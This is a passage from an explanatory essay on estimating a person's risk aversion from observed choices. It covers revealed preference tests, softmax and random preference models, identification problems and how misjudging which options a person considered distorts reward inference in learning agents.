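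A single choice can also produce a contradiction. Suppose he takes the $60-or-$40 gamble when the original gamble and the sure $50 are also on offer. Rejecting the original gamble implies that his γ is at least about 1.1, while rejecting the sure $50 implies that it is at most 0. No utility function in the constant-relative-risk-aversion family can explain this choice, but one that gets steeper between $40 and $60 and flattens above $60 could. He may also never have noticed the sure $50, in which case the learner should drop the upper bound on γ.

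An empty range for γ therefore shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. Averaging the bounds would hide the problem. In the first example it would give γ = 1.5, a value that contradicts both of the man's choices.

### Revealed preference theory

Economists applied this reasoning to shopping long before anyone applied it to AI agents. In 1938, Paul Samuelson objected that economists had discredited utility as a psychological concept but still relied on "vestigial traces of the utility concept." He wanted a theory of consumers that referred only to what people bought and at what prices. Its central idea is that someone who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, a consistent person shouldn't later reveal a strict preference for the second.

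Echenique (2019) explains in *New developments in revealed preference theory* that the theory can cover risk if the goods are payments that depend on what happens. Suppose a woman can buy heads tickets, which pay $1 if a coin lands heads, and tails tickets, which pay $1 if it lands tails. On Monday, heads tickets cost 40 cents and tails tickets cost 60 cents. She spends $60 on 30 heads tickets and 80 tails tickets. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she spends $60 on 80 heads tickets and 30 tails tickets. On each day, the other day's bundle would have cost only $50. She has therefore revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other, and no utility function that always increases with money can explain her choices.

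Contradictions can also run through a longer chain, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles of any length in which at least one preference is strict. The economist Sydney Afriat showed that if a finite set of purchases passes this test, some utility function fits it. He presented the theorem in a 1964 discussion paper, *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, and published it in a journal in 1967. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, credit him as the first to find conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for such a fit.

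The theorem turns the search for a utility function into a search for two numbers per purchase. For purchase t, let pₜ be the prices, xₜ the bundle, Vₜ the bundle's utility and λₜ the value of an extra dollar at the time. The data satisfy GARP exactly when there are numbers, with every λₜ positive, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

Vₛ ≤ Vₜ + λₜ(cost of xₛ at prices pₜ − cost of xₜ at prices pₜ)

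If bundle s would have cost $10 less than the bundle she bought at time t, it must be worth less to her by at least the value of $10 at that time. These inequalities also come from rejected options, but here the theory assumes she considered everything she could afford.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, treats Afriat's theorem as a form of inverse reinforcement learning and uses it to infer a radar's objective. A standard linear programme can check whether Afriat's inequalities have a solution. If they do, many utility functions fit, and Krishnamurthy argues that a learner should keep the whole set instead of picking one. The set can be very wide when there are few purchases, and the inequalities always have a solution when there is only one.

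Real shoppers often violate GARP by small amounts, so economists also measure the size of the violation. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a relaxed version of GARP that counts a bundle as rejected only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the person spent. For the woman with the tickets, the contradiction disappears once e falls below 50/60, or about 0.83, which means roughly that she wasted up to 17 per cent of her budget. A learner might ignore a contradiction that disappears once e falls below 0.99, but it should be wary of fitting any utility function to someone whose contradiction lasts until 0.83.

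### Testing expected utility

GARP requires only that some utility function over bundles fits the data. Expected utility with known probabilities is a stricter requirement. The woman's Monday purchase passes GARP when taken alone. But she could have bought 80 heads and 30 tails for $10 less, and if the coin is fair, that bundle would have given her the same chances of the same payoffs. Echenique explains that a risk-averse person who maximises expected utility will hold more of the more expensive ticket only if they think its outcome is more likely. If we don't know what she believed about the coin, we can't tell whether she has unusual preferences or thought it was biased towards tails.

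A less puzzling purchase can fix γ exactly. Suppose that at the Monday prices she buys 90 heads and 60 tails. At the best mix, the last dollar spent on each kind of ticket must add the same expected utility, which for a fair coin means

(heads tickets / tails tickets)^γ = price of tails / price of heads

Here 1.5^γ = 1.5, so γ = 1. We get a single number rather than a range because she rejected bundles with slightly more heads and others with slightly more tails, and together these bound γ from above and below.

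Suppose heads later cost 20 cents and tails 80 cents, and she buys 100 heads and 50 tails. The same formula then gives 2^γ = 4, so γ = 2. No single γ fits both purchases, but a risk-averse utility function outside this family does. The learner could therefore keep expected utility and drop the assumption that relative risk aversion is constant.

Hal Varian in 1983, and Richard Green and Sanjay Srivastava in 1986, found versions of Afriat's inequalities for expected utility. Echenique notes that most such tests also assume risk aversion, so someone who likes risk can fail them despite maximising expected utility. A later method by Matthew Polisson and others avoids this by checking whether any increasing utility function fits the amounts in the data, whichever way it curves.

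Another test, similar to one that Peter Fishburn proposed in 1975, compares combinations of chosen and rejected options. Suppose a man strictly prefers a sure $50 to the $100-or-$25 gamble. He then faces a second choice in which he has a 0.8 probability of getting nothing, whatever he chooses. With the remaining 0.2 probability, he can have either the $50 or the gamble, and this time he chooses the gamble.

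A lottery could give him his pick from the first choice with probability 1/6 and his pick from the second with probability 5/6. He would then have a 1/6 chance of $50, a 1/12 chance each of $100 and $25, and a 2/3 chance of nothing. A lottery that gave him the rejected options with the same probabilities would have exactly the same chances of each outcome. Under expected utility, the lottery over his picks must be strictly better than the lottery over the rejected options, which is impossible because they are identical. So expected utility can't explain both choices with any utility function, although some rank-dependent theories can.

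## Estimating a utility function from many imperfect choices

Contradictions are too common for a learner to discard every record that has one. *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models* (Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp, 2022) cites studies in which people offered the same pair of gambles twice made the same choice only about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. If each choice imposed a strict inequality, a few dozen choices would often rule out every value of γ. The usual solution is to replace each inequality with a probability. The learner then calculates how likely the whole record would be under each γ, so one odd choice makes a value less plausible without ruling it out.

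### The softmax choice rule

The most common way to assign these probabilities is the softmax choice rule:

P(option i) = exp(λVᵢ) / [exp(λV₁) + exp(λV₂) + … + exp(λVₙ)]

Vᵢ is the value of option i to the person, which depends on γ, and λ is the person's sensitivity to differences in value. If λ is zero, the person picks at random. As λ rises, they choose the best option more reliably. Economists call this the logit rule, and AI researchers often call people who follow it Boltzmann-rational. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) applies this rule to robots that learn from people's demonstrations, comparisons and corrections.

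The numerator contains only the option the person took. The unchosen options are in the denominator, so the learner can't calculate the probability without them.

The randomness in the formula has at least two interpretations. The person may make mistakes, or they may choose well for reasons that the record leaves out. Rawat and Rust describe how economists take the second view by assuming that the person can see things the researcher can't. An agent should probably correct its user's mistakes and respect the unrecorded reasons, but the formula is the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell from a good fit whether the randomness comes from mistakes or unrecorded reasons.

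To combine choices, the learner multiplies their probabilities and applies Bayes' rule:

P(γ | record) ∝ P(γ) × P(choice 1 | γ) × P(choice 2 | γ) × …

P(γ) is the prior, the learner's belief about γ before it sees any choices. The result is the posterior.

### One update in numbers

Suppose a learner thinks a man's γ is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The man takes a sure $50 over a gamble that is equally likely to pay $100 or $25. The learner uses certainty equivalents as the values in the softmax rule, with a sensitivity of 0.2 per dollar.

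| γ | Value of the gamble | Probability of taking the $50 | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $62.50 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 1 | $50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 2 | $40 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

For γ = 2, the sure amount is worth $10 more than the gamble, so the probability of choosing it is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 × 10)), or 0.88. Dividing each of the three probabilities by their sum gives the posterior. A strict inequality would have ruled out γ = 0. Here γ = 0 keeps a posterior probability of 5 per cent, because a risk-neutral man would occasionally take the $50 by mistake.

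If the gamble is missing from the record, the denominator has a term only for the $50. The man then takes the $50 with probability 1 whatever his γ, so the posterior is the same as the prior.

More choices soon outweigh a single error. If he faces the same pair ten times and takes the $50 nine times, the probability that γ = 2 rises to 97 per cent, assuming his errors are independent.

The posterior can be the same whether or not his choices contradict each other, though. Suppose he takes the $50 over the gamble and later takes the gamble over a sure $40. Any γ between 1 and 2 is consistent with both choices, and the posterior is 0.08, 0.46 and 0.46. If he reverses both choices, no γ fits, but the posterior is the same. The reversal divides the likelihood by about 7.4 at every γ, and this factor cancels out when the learner rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

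The learner can detect the problem by checking how probable the recorded choices were. Averaged over the prior, the consistent pair of choices had a probability of 0.32 and the contradictory pair 0.04. Someone choosing at random would produce each pair with a probability of 0.25. A learner that estimates λ as well as γ would therefore lower its estimate of λ after seeing the contradictory pair.

### When more risk aversion looks like less

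Many economists have used expected utility as the value V in the softmax rule. Apesteguia and Ballester object that the rule can then predict that a more risk-averse person is more likely to gamble than a less risk-averse one.

With the same gamble, the same sure $50 and a sensitivity of 200, the expected utilities at γ = 2 are −0.025 for the gamble and −0.02 for the $50. The difference of 0.005 gives a 0.73 probability of choosing the $50. At γ = 3, the utility function is −1/(2x²), and the expected utilities are −0.000425 and −0.0002. The difference shrinks to 0.000225, so the probability of choosing the $50 falls to 0.51. The more cautious man appears almost indifferent, although he would accept about $34 for certain instead of the gamble.

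This happens because the standard formula moves the utilities of all payoffs above $1 towards zero as γ rises. The ranking of the options doesn't change, but softmax also uses the size of the difference between their utilities, which shrinks. Apesteguia and Ballester show that the problem affects every pair of gambles with a single cutoff, as long as neither gamble is better at every γ and all payoffs are at least 1. Other rules that add independent, identically distributed noise to each expected utility have the same problem.

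In our example, the probability of taking the $50 peaks at 0.99 when γ is about 1.26. If a learner holds the sensitivity at 200 and a man takes the $50 on 73 per cent of occasions, his γ could be 2 or only about 1.02. If he takes it every time, the best-fitting γ is 1.26, however cautious he really is. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten moves the peak to a γ of about 1.16, and recording the same payoffs in cents instead of dollars also moves it.

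Apesteguia and Ballester tested how much this matters with 7,928 choices between gambles by 253 Danish adults. For the whole group, softmax on expected utility gave a γ of 0.66, and a model without the problem gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse fifth, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. Nobody knows these people's true γ, so the gap alone doesn't prove which estimate is better, but it is largest for the most risk-averse people, as the theory predicts.

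Conte and Hey (2026) reply in *REDRUM* that the problem distorts estimates only under restrictive assumptions about noise. If the learner estimates λ together with γ, a higher λ can compensate for the smaller differences in utility. In our example, raising λ from 200 to 20,000 gives a man with γ = 3 a 0.99 probability of taking the $50. They add that distortions can return when choices on different scales share one noise level, and that letting the noise vary in a simple way makes the estimates stable again.

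Apesteguia and Ballester first estimated λ separately for the most risk-averse fifth of people in the Danish data. When they used the whole group's λ instead, softmax on expected utility gave this fifth a γ of only about 0.7, compared with 1.9 for the alternative model. When Keffert and Schweizer estimated γ for each person in the same data, using one noise level for everyone, the estimates fell in a narrow range. A company that fits a single λ to all its customers could therefore conclude that the most cautious ones are about as risk-averse as everyone else.

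### Putting the noise somewhere else

The model that Apesteguia and Ballester recommend adds noise to γ itself. In this random preference model, the man's γ varies a little from one choice to the next, and each time he takes whichever option is best for his γ at that moment. If the variation follows a logistic distribution, the probability that he takes the safer of two options is

P(safer option) = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(γ − c))]

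Here c is the cutoff at which the options are equally good, and λ now measures sensitivity per unit of γ. The probability always rises with γ. The Danish estimate of λ was about 2.5, which gives the last column below:

| γ | Softmax on expected utility (λ = 200) | Softmax on certainty equivalents (λ = 0.2 per dollar) | Random preference model (λ = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
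| 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

*Probability of taking a sure $50 over equal chances of $100 or $25.*

On its own, a random preference model gives zero probability to an option that is never best at any γ. If the man even once takes a sure $20 over a gamble that always pays at least $25, the likelihood is zero for every γ, and the learner can't tell which γ fits his choices best. Apesteguia and Ballester solve this by allowing a small probability that the person picks the wrong option by accident, which they estimate at 5 per cent in the Danish data.

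The second repair is to use certainty equivalents, as in the first update. This always works when one option is a sure amount. As γ rises, the sure amount's value stays the same while the gamble's certainty equivalent falls, so the probability of choosing the sure amount rises steadily.

When both options are gambles, both certainty equivalents fall as γ rises, and the gap between them can shrink. For the $100-or-$25 gamble and a milder one with equal chances of $70 or $40, the gap grows until γ is about 5.6, when the milder gamble is worth $16.71 more, and then shrinks slowly towards $15. A reversal at such a high γ would affect few learners. But Keffert and Schweizer found one at a much lower γ in a Danish pair where the riskier gamble paid 4,500 or 50 kroner and the safer one 2,500 or 1,000, with equal chances. The probability of choosing the safer gamble starts to fall at γ = 1.67, well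 within the normal range. They found reversals in 36 of the 40 pairs, and the other four were choices between two sure amounts.

They propose instead measuring how much better one gamble is by the amount someone would have to add to every payoff of the worse gamble to make the two equally good. For the $100-or-$25 and $70-or-$40 gambles, this amount is about $8.30 at γ = 2 and $14.10 at γ = 5, and it approaches $15 as γ rises further. When these amounts are used in the softmax rule, the safer gamble becomes steadily more likely to be chosen as γ rises, at least when both gambles have two outcomes with the same probabilities. In the Danish data, this method and the random preference model gave fairly similar estimates.

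The two methods differ more when the stakes change. A gamble between $1,000 and $250 has the same cutoff against a sure $500 as the original gamble has against $50, so a random preference model predicts the same error rate for both choices. A model that compares certainty equivalents, with a sensitivity of 0.2 per dollar, predicts that a man with γ = 2 takes the original gamble over the $50 12 per cent of the time but almost never takes the larger gamble over the $500. Keffert and Schweizer cite evidence that choice probabilities do depend on how strongly people prefer an option. Still, someone who often misjudges a small gamble by $10 would probably sometimes misjudge a large one by $100.

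Another model, from *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), divides the difference in expected utility by a measure of how far apart the two payoff distributions are. In this model, people make more mistakes when the options are harder to compare.

Portfolio choices have a simpler solution. The quantity wμ − γw²σ²/2 from the share rule is linear in γ, so the difference between two portfolios doesn't fade as γ rises. Apesteguia and Ballester show that softmax on this kind of measure (average payoff minus a multiple of variance) never has the reversal problem.

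### When copying becomes almost the same method

A behavioural cloning system for an investor might choose among three fixed actions: buy, sell or do nothing. It could instead receive a list of the options available at the time, score each one from its recorded features, and use softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. Training would still maximise the log-likelihood of the investor's choices.

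This is almost exactly a discrete choice model, the standard tool economists use to study choices from a list. Both include the unchosen options in the denominator. But in an economist's model of risky choice, payoffs and probabilities affect the score only through a utility function, whereas the cloner can use any function of the features that fits the record. If the economist's score is λ times the certainty equivalent, λ and γ are enough to score any gamble.

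The difference between cloning the man's choices and learning his utility function shows when the options change, as it did with the clone that had never seen a volatile market. Suppose every gamble in the record had equal chances of two payoffs, and someone now offers him a gamble that pays $100 with probability 0.9 and $25 otherwise. The cloner might treat it like the original gamble. A learner with a utility function and γ = 2 calculates that it is worth about $77 to him.

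But the cloner can learn patterns that a utility function leaves out. Perhaps the man often picks the top option on the screen. If the app usually puts the safest option there, a learner that uses only payoffs and probabilities will treat this habit as risk aversion. Adding screen position to the score as a separate term would let the learner estimate both effects, provided the order of the options varies.

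### Separating curvature from noise

Even a perfect record of the options leaves some things unknown. The identification problem, as economists call it, is whether even unlimited data could single out one utility function.

We can't determine the scale of utility from choices alone. If we multiply all of someone's utilities by ten and divide λ by ten, every choice probability stays the same, so we can't tell whether the person has strong preferences and makes large errors or has weak preferences and makes small ones. Measuring value in dollars sets the scale by convention, and λ is then the sensitivity per dollar.

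A learner can also confuse curvature with noise. Olschewski and colleagues describe two choices:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 with probability 0.63, otherwise 18 | 56 with probability 0.98, otherwise 8 |
| 2 | 47 with probability 0.24, otherwise 27 | 45 with probability 0.88, otherwise 29 |

With a suitable sensitivity for each, a slightly risk-averse person (γ = 0.2) and a slightly risk-seeking one (γ = −0.2) both take the second option about 74 per cent of the time in the first choice and 63 per cent in the second. The exact probabilities differ a little, so enough data would tell the two people apart, but no realistic record would be long enough.

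The second options pay far more on average, 55 against 32 and 43 against 32, so both people prefer them. In simulations, Olschewski and colleagues got more accurate estimates from pairs whose cutoffs lay within the plausible range of γ than from random pairs or from sets that earlier researchers had designed. Repeating a pair helps a learner measure noise. If a man with γ = 2 and a sensitivity of 0.2 per dollar chose between the $50 and the gamble twice, the probability that he would make the same choice both times would be about 79 per cent, which is within the range that experiments find.

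### Separating curvature from probability weighting

Probability weighting, as in rank-dependent theories, can also look like curvature in the utility function. A man who values the $100-or-$25 gamble at $40 may have γ = 2, or he may have a straight utility function and put a weight of 0.2 on the $100 instead of 0.5. Asking him about this gamble repeatedly wouldn't tell us which is true.

Other gambles can. The last column below assumes that his weight on the better outcome is its probability raised to the power 2.32, which turns 0.5 into 0.2:

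| Gamble | Value with γ = 2 and no weighting | Value with straight utility and weighting |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or $25, equal chances | $40 | $40 |
| $1,000 or $250, equal chances | $400 | $400 |
| $100 or $80, equal chances | $88.89 | $84 |
| $100 with probability 0.9, otherwise $25 | $76.92 | $83.72 |

Bringing the payoffs closer together helps tell the two explanations apart. Curvature matters little over a narrow range, but if the man is weighting the probabilities, he still treats the better outcome as unlikely. If he turns down the $100-or-$80 gamble for a sure $86, that is evidence for weighting. Raising the stakes doesn't help, because the predictions of both explanations scale up in proportion.

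Changing the probability also separates the explanations, but only because we assumed a formula for the weights. Without a formula, his weight on a 0.9 chance is a new unknown, and some value of it would fit any choice he makes. The learner would then need several gambles with different payoffs at each probability. A trading record may not contain enough of these, and choices made over time add further ambiguity about rewards.

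Whether a choice is evidence of probability weighting also depends on the model of noise. The man in an earlier example preferred a sure $50 to the gamble, but chose the gamble when each option had only a 0.2 chance of happening. Economists call this switch the common ratio effect, and expected utility rules it out for a person who never makes mistakes.

Softmax adds noise to expected utilities, so its predictions depend on the size of the difference between them. Replacing each option with a 0.2 chance of getting it cuts that difference to a fifth. If the person took the $50 in 88 per cent of the original choices, softmax predicts that they will take the 0.2 chance of $50 only 60 per cent of the time, even with no probability weighting. In a random preference model with expected utility, the two percentages should be equal. A drop from 88 to 60 per cent would therefore be evidence against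 expected utility under the random preference model but not under softmax.

*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) recommends a test that works under both. It counts only cases where the majority choice switches. Of 143 experimental studies, 41 per cent pass this test for the common ratio effect and 7 per cent show the reverse. But in a more recent experiment with a wider range of payoffs and probabilities, each pattern appeared only 10 per cent of the time. The effect therefore seems real but depends heavily on which gambles people face.

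*Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) shows that if a learner lets γ vary randomly and also drops expected utility, different distributions of preferences can produce the same choice frequencies. Recording how often each combination of choices from several lists occurs can help, and in some cases identifies a single distribution.

### Fixed theories and learned ones

So far the learner has fitted one or two numbers to a formula that someone else chose. If the formula is wrong, the numbers may be misleading. *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023) tested 72 people without assuming a particular utility function. Only two were consistent with expected utility, and only one of those with risk aversion as economists model it. A popular method that assumes a formula made risk aversion look widespread, and the paper attributes this result to the formula.

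A more general theory than expected utility may not be enough. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, compared two well-known departures from expected utility across a wide range of gambles and found patterns that no prominent theory explains.

The alternative is to let a neural network or another flexible system learn the rule. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes how to measure how much a fixed theory misses by comparing its prediction error with that of a naive rule and with the lowest error achievable from the same information. If the naive rule's error is 100, the theory's is 64 and the lowest achievable is 60, the theory has removed 36 of a possible 40 points, so it is 90 per cent complete. In several studies of simple gambles, including some with two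 and three outcomes, economic models were nearly complete when researchers used flexible algorithms as the benchmark.

Larger datasets leave room for improvement, but perhaps not much. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) used a program that searches for short formulas on a dataset of 8,931 choice problems, each with about 50 human choices. The program rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory. A formula resembling prospect theory predicted the preferred option 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 82.33 per cent for a version of prospect theory built with neural networks. The best formula it found was slightly more complex. Like prospect theory, it transforms payoffs and probabilities nonlinearly, but it then gives most weight to the ways each option is better than the other.

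Flexible systems do badly when data are scarce. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports that in a 2015 competition to predict choices between gambles, a psychological theory called BEAST beat every standard machine learning method that saw only the payoffs and probabilities. According to *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019), BEAST treats people as mentally sampling possible outcomes, with some bias, and doesn't share the assumptions of expected utility or prospect theory. *Cognitive Model Priors* then trained a neural network first on artificial choices generated from theory and then on human ones, and this network made smaller errors than the theory alone. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) tried the same approach with gambles described in words, starting from 20,000 choices that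 BEAST had labelled.

A personal agent has far less data about its user than these studies had about people in general. The large datasets also pool many people's answers, so a system can predict that 70 per cent of people will take a sure $50 without knowing whether its user will. Pooled data can supply a realistic prior and a better formula for how people weigh payoffs and probabilities, but evidence about the user's γ has to come from the user's own choices.

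## What goes wrong when the considered options are guessed

The softmax rule needs a list of the options the person was choosing between. An app can record everything that was for sale, but not which items the person considered, so the learner usually has to guess.

Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that a learner can miss options the user considered, or assume comparisons the user never made and so infer preferences the user never expressed. They suggest balancing the two errors, but these affect an estimate of risk aversion very differently.

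### Misreading a sure $50

Suppose a screen shows the gamble with equal chances of $100 or $25, the milder gamble with equal chances of $70 or $40, and a sure $50. A man with γ = 1.5 scrolls past the milder gamble without noticing it, compares the other two options and takes the $50. The first gamble is worth about $44 to him, so he made no mistake. We can correctly infer from his choice that his γ is at least 1.

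A learner that assumes he considered everything on the screen will also count the milder gamble as rejected and conclude that his γ is at least 2.5. But the milder gamble is worth nearly $52 to him, and he would have taken it if he had seen it. If stocks have a volatility of 20 per cent and return 4 per cent more than the safe account, the share rule puts 67 per cent of his savings in stocks at his true γ, but at most 40 per cent at the learner's estimate.

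Now suppose a man with γ = 3 weighs all three options and takes the $50, but the record omits the milder gamble. The learner concludes that his γ is at least 1, when the full record would have shown that it is at least 2.5. The lower bound of 1 is true but weak, and it becomes dangerous only if an agent treats it as an estimate. The agent would then put all his savings in stocks, instead of the third that suits γ = 3.

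People make a related mistake about each other. *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others' Preferences* reports six experiments in which 10,092 American adults predicted how much other people liked the options those people had chosen. Someone who picks from a large set is more likely to find an option they really like, but the participants consistently underestimated this effect. A person asked to check the learner's conclusions may therefore miss the error.

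### Choice set misspecification

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, trace the two main ways of handling it to papers by Charles Manski in 1977 and Daniel McFadden in 1978. In AI, Freedman and colleagues introduced it in 2020 as a problem for robots that learn from people, and called it choice set misspecification.

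In one example, a shop sells peanuts in an expensive, flashy pack and in a cheaper, dull-looking pack that holds more. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that this person likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

The paper uses a framework that treats every kind of feedback, such as a demonstration or a correction, as a choice from a set. Write C_H for the set the human really chooses from and C_R for the set the robot assumes. When the human chooses c, the robot updates its beliefs about the reward parameters θ:

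P(θ | c, C_R) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β r_θ(c′))

The sum runs over all options c′ in C_R, r_θ(c) is the reward from option c, and β is the sensitivity that earlier formulas called λ. The human's choice depends on C_H, but the robot's calculation does not include C_H. If the human picks something outside C_R, the robot can tell that its assumption was wrong, and the authors recommend that it fall back on a safe behaviour. They therefore study only cases where the choice is in both sets.

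They sort these cases into five classes, each labeled with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the human considered the best option across both sets, judged by the human's true reward, and B if only the robot's set contains it. The number is 1 if the robot's set only omits options the human considered, 2 if it only adds options, and 3 if it does both. Class B1 can't exist, because without additions the robot's set contains only options the human considered.

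The gambles can illustrate all five if we add a wild gamble with equal chances of $250 or $10. Someone whose γ is above 1 prefers the original gamble to the wild one.

| Class | His γ | He considers | He takes | Learner assumes | Correct conclusion | Learner's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | Original, milder, $50 | $50 | Original, $50 | γ at least 2.5 | γ at least 1 |
| A2 | 3 | Original, $50 | $50 | Original, milder, $50 | γ at least 1 | γ at least 2.5 |
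| A3 | 3 | Original, $50 | $50 | Milder, $50 | γ at least 1 | γ at least 2.5 |
| B2 | 1.5 | Original, $50 | $50 | Original, milder, $50 | γ at least 1 | γ at least 2.5 (false) |
| B3 | 2 | Wild, original | Original | Original, milder, $50 | γ at least 1 | γ at most 0.72 (false) |

The A2 and B2 rows differ only in the man's γ. In the A2 row he is cautious enough that he would have rejected the milder gamble anyway, so the learner's unjustified bound is true by luck. The learner can't check which of these two classes it is in, because that depends on the γ it is estimating.

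### The gridworld experiments

Freedman and colleagues tested the classes in four simulated worlds, each a 20-by-20 grid with varying amounts of lava in its squares and a goal in the lower right corner. A path's reward depended on how much lava it crossed, how long it took and whether it reached the goal, which was worth 2 points. The robot was given the goal's value but had to infer the weights on lava and time from a path that a simulated human demonstrated.

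For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of sets in each world, which gave 24 cases. The human always demonstrated the best path in C_H. The robot updated its beliefs using C_R and then planned its own path. Regret is the true reward of the path the robot would have planned if it had known C_H, minus the true reward of the path it did plan. It is negative when the wrong set happens to help.

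| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | 2.059 | 6.38 |

The median loss was zero in every class, so the wrong set often made no difference to how well the robot did. The mean for B3 is high because of a few very large losses. The largest was 24.7 points, which alone accounts for half of the mean. The largest losses in A3 and B2 were 1.2 and 1.6 points. With only 24 cases per class, the means for the three A classes are too close to zero to rank.

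The authors acknowledge that random sets are not very realistic, so they also tested a plausible human bias in a fifth world. The simulated human considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people may take "goal" to mean the place to stop. The best path avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal, so the human never considered it and demonstrated a long path through some lava. This one unconsidered path was enough to give the robot a regret of 0.666, because the robot assumed that the human had rejected it.

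### How a preference gets reversed

Class B3 is the only one in which the human's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. In one of the paper's examples, the human has two bad paths to choose from and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contains the chosen path and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the path the human rejected. The chosen path is the longest in this set and has the most lava, so the robot infers that the human likes long paths and lava, when the human actually dislikes both.

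The same thing happens to the man in the B3 row, who takes the original gamble because the only alternative he sees is far riskier. His choice is a sign of caution, but a learner that counts the milder gamble and the sure $50 among the options he turned down infers that he is bold.

Allowing for mistakes softens the error but doesn't remove it. Suppose the learner starts with equal probabilities for γ = 0, 1 and 2, and uses the softmax rule on certainty equivalents with a sensitivity of 0.2 per dollar:

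| Options the learner assumes | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild, original (correct) | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Original, milder, $50 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| All four | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Original only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Putting the wild gamble back on the list prevents the reversal, because a risk-neutral man would almost never turn it down. The learner still underestimates his caution, because it assumes he also turned down two safer options. With strict inequalities, the list of all four options would require γ to be both at least 1 and at most 0.72, and this contradiction would at least show that something was wrong.

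### When the errors cancel out

Freedman and colleagues also prove that choice set misspecification does no harm on average if two conditions hold. Any pair of sets must be as likely as the same pair with the human's and robot's sets swapped, and the human must make the same choice from either set.

To prove this, let R(C) be the true reward the robot earns if it interprets the human's choice using the set C. When the human considers X and the robot assumes Y, the regret is R(X) − R(Y). When the sets are swapped, the human makes the same choice, so the regret is R(Y) − R(X). These two regrets sum to zero and the two cases are equally likely, so the average regret over all pairs is zero. This is why the results for A1 and A2 differ only in sign, with the apparent benefit of A2 equal in size to the harm of A1.

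The second condition holds for the man with γ = 3, who takes the $50 with or without the milder gamble, but it fails for the man with γ = 1.5, who would switch to the milder gamble if he noticed it. The first condition is also unlikely to hold for a shopping or trading app. An app that treats everything for sale as considered will nearly always assume that users considered more options than they did, and it will make too few of the opposite errors to cancel these out. Even if the errors did average zero over many users, an individual user's savings could still be in the wrong portfolio.

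### Assuming too many options or too few

Based on these results, Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming the human considered more options. This makes the damaging class B3 less likely, because B3 occurs only when the robot leaves out an option the human considered. It also makes A2 more likely, but mean regret in A2 was slightly negative.

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the opposite advice. In its example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright but can't control the arm well enough, and at best spills three quarters of the coffee. If the robot assumes that the person could have demonstrated any movement, it will infer that the person wanted to spill the coffee.

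They prove their result for people who never make mistakes. If the assumed set is too large, the robot can become certain of the wrong reward. If the set is too small, the robot at worst learns nothing. The same argument applies to γ, because an error-free person satisfies every inequality that comes from an option they really considered. Leaving out some of these inequalities can only widen the range for γ, so the true value stays inside it. An inequality from an option the person never saw can exclude the true value, as it did for the man with γ = 1.5.

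The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they compare different mistakes. Jonnavittula and Losey compare a set that is only too large with one that is only too small, so B3, which combines both mistakes, never arises in their analysis. Freedman and colleagues are worried about B3. A learner can avoid it by adding options until the set includes everything the person considered, which leads to A2 or B2, or by removing options until the set includes nothing the person didn't see, which leads to A1 at worst.

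Even the gridworld results don't clearly favour adding options. Going by the mean regrets, a larger set does better than a smaller one only if fewer than about 30 per cent of cases include an unseen option better than the human's choice. The samples are too small for that figure to be reliable, but an investor who can choose from thousands of funds has almost certainly overlooked a better one. Jonnavittula and Losey's advice therefore seems safer for learning risk attitudes.

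The results on confidence also conflict. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a larger assumed set makes an error-free learner more confident. In the gridworlds, robots in class A2 were on average less confident than they would have been with the correct set, and robots in A1 were more confident. The difference may come from the gridworld robots' use of the softmax rule. With the three candidate values of γ above, choosing the $50 when the original gamble is the only alternative gives γ = 2 a probability of 0.60. Adding the milder gamble to the list lowers this to 0.57 and raises the probability of γ = 0 from 0.05 to 0.08. At γ = 2 the milder gamble is slightly better than the $50, so adding it counts most heavily against γ = 2, the value the learner had favoured.

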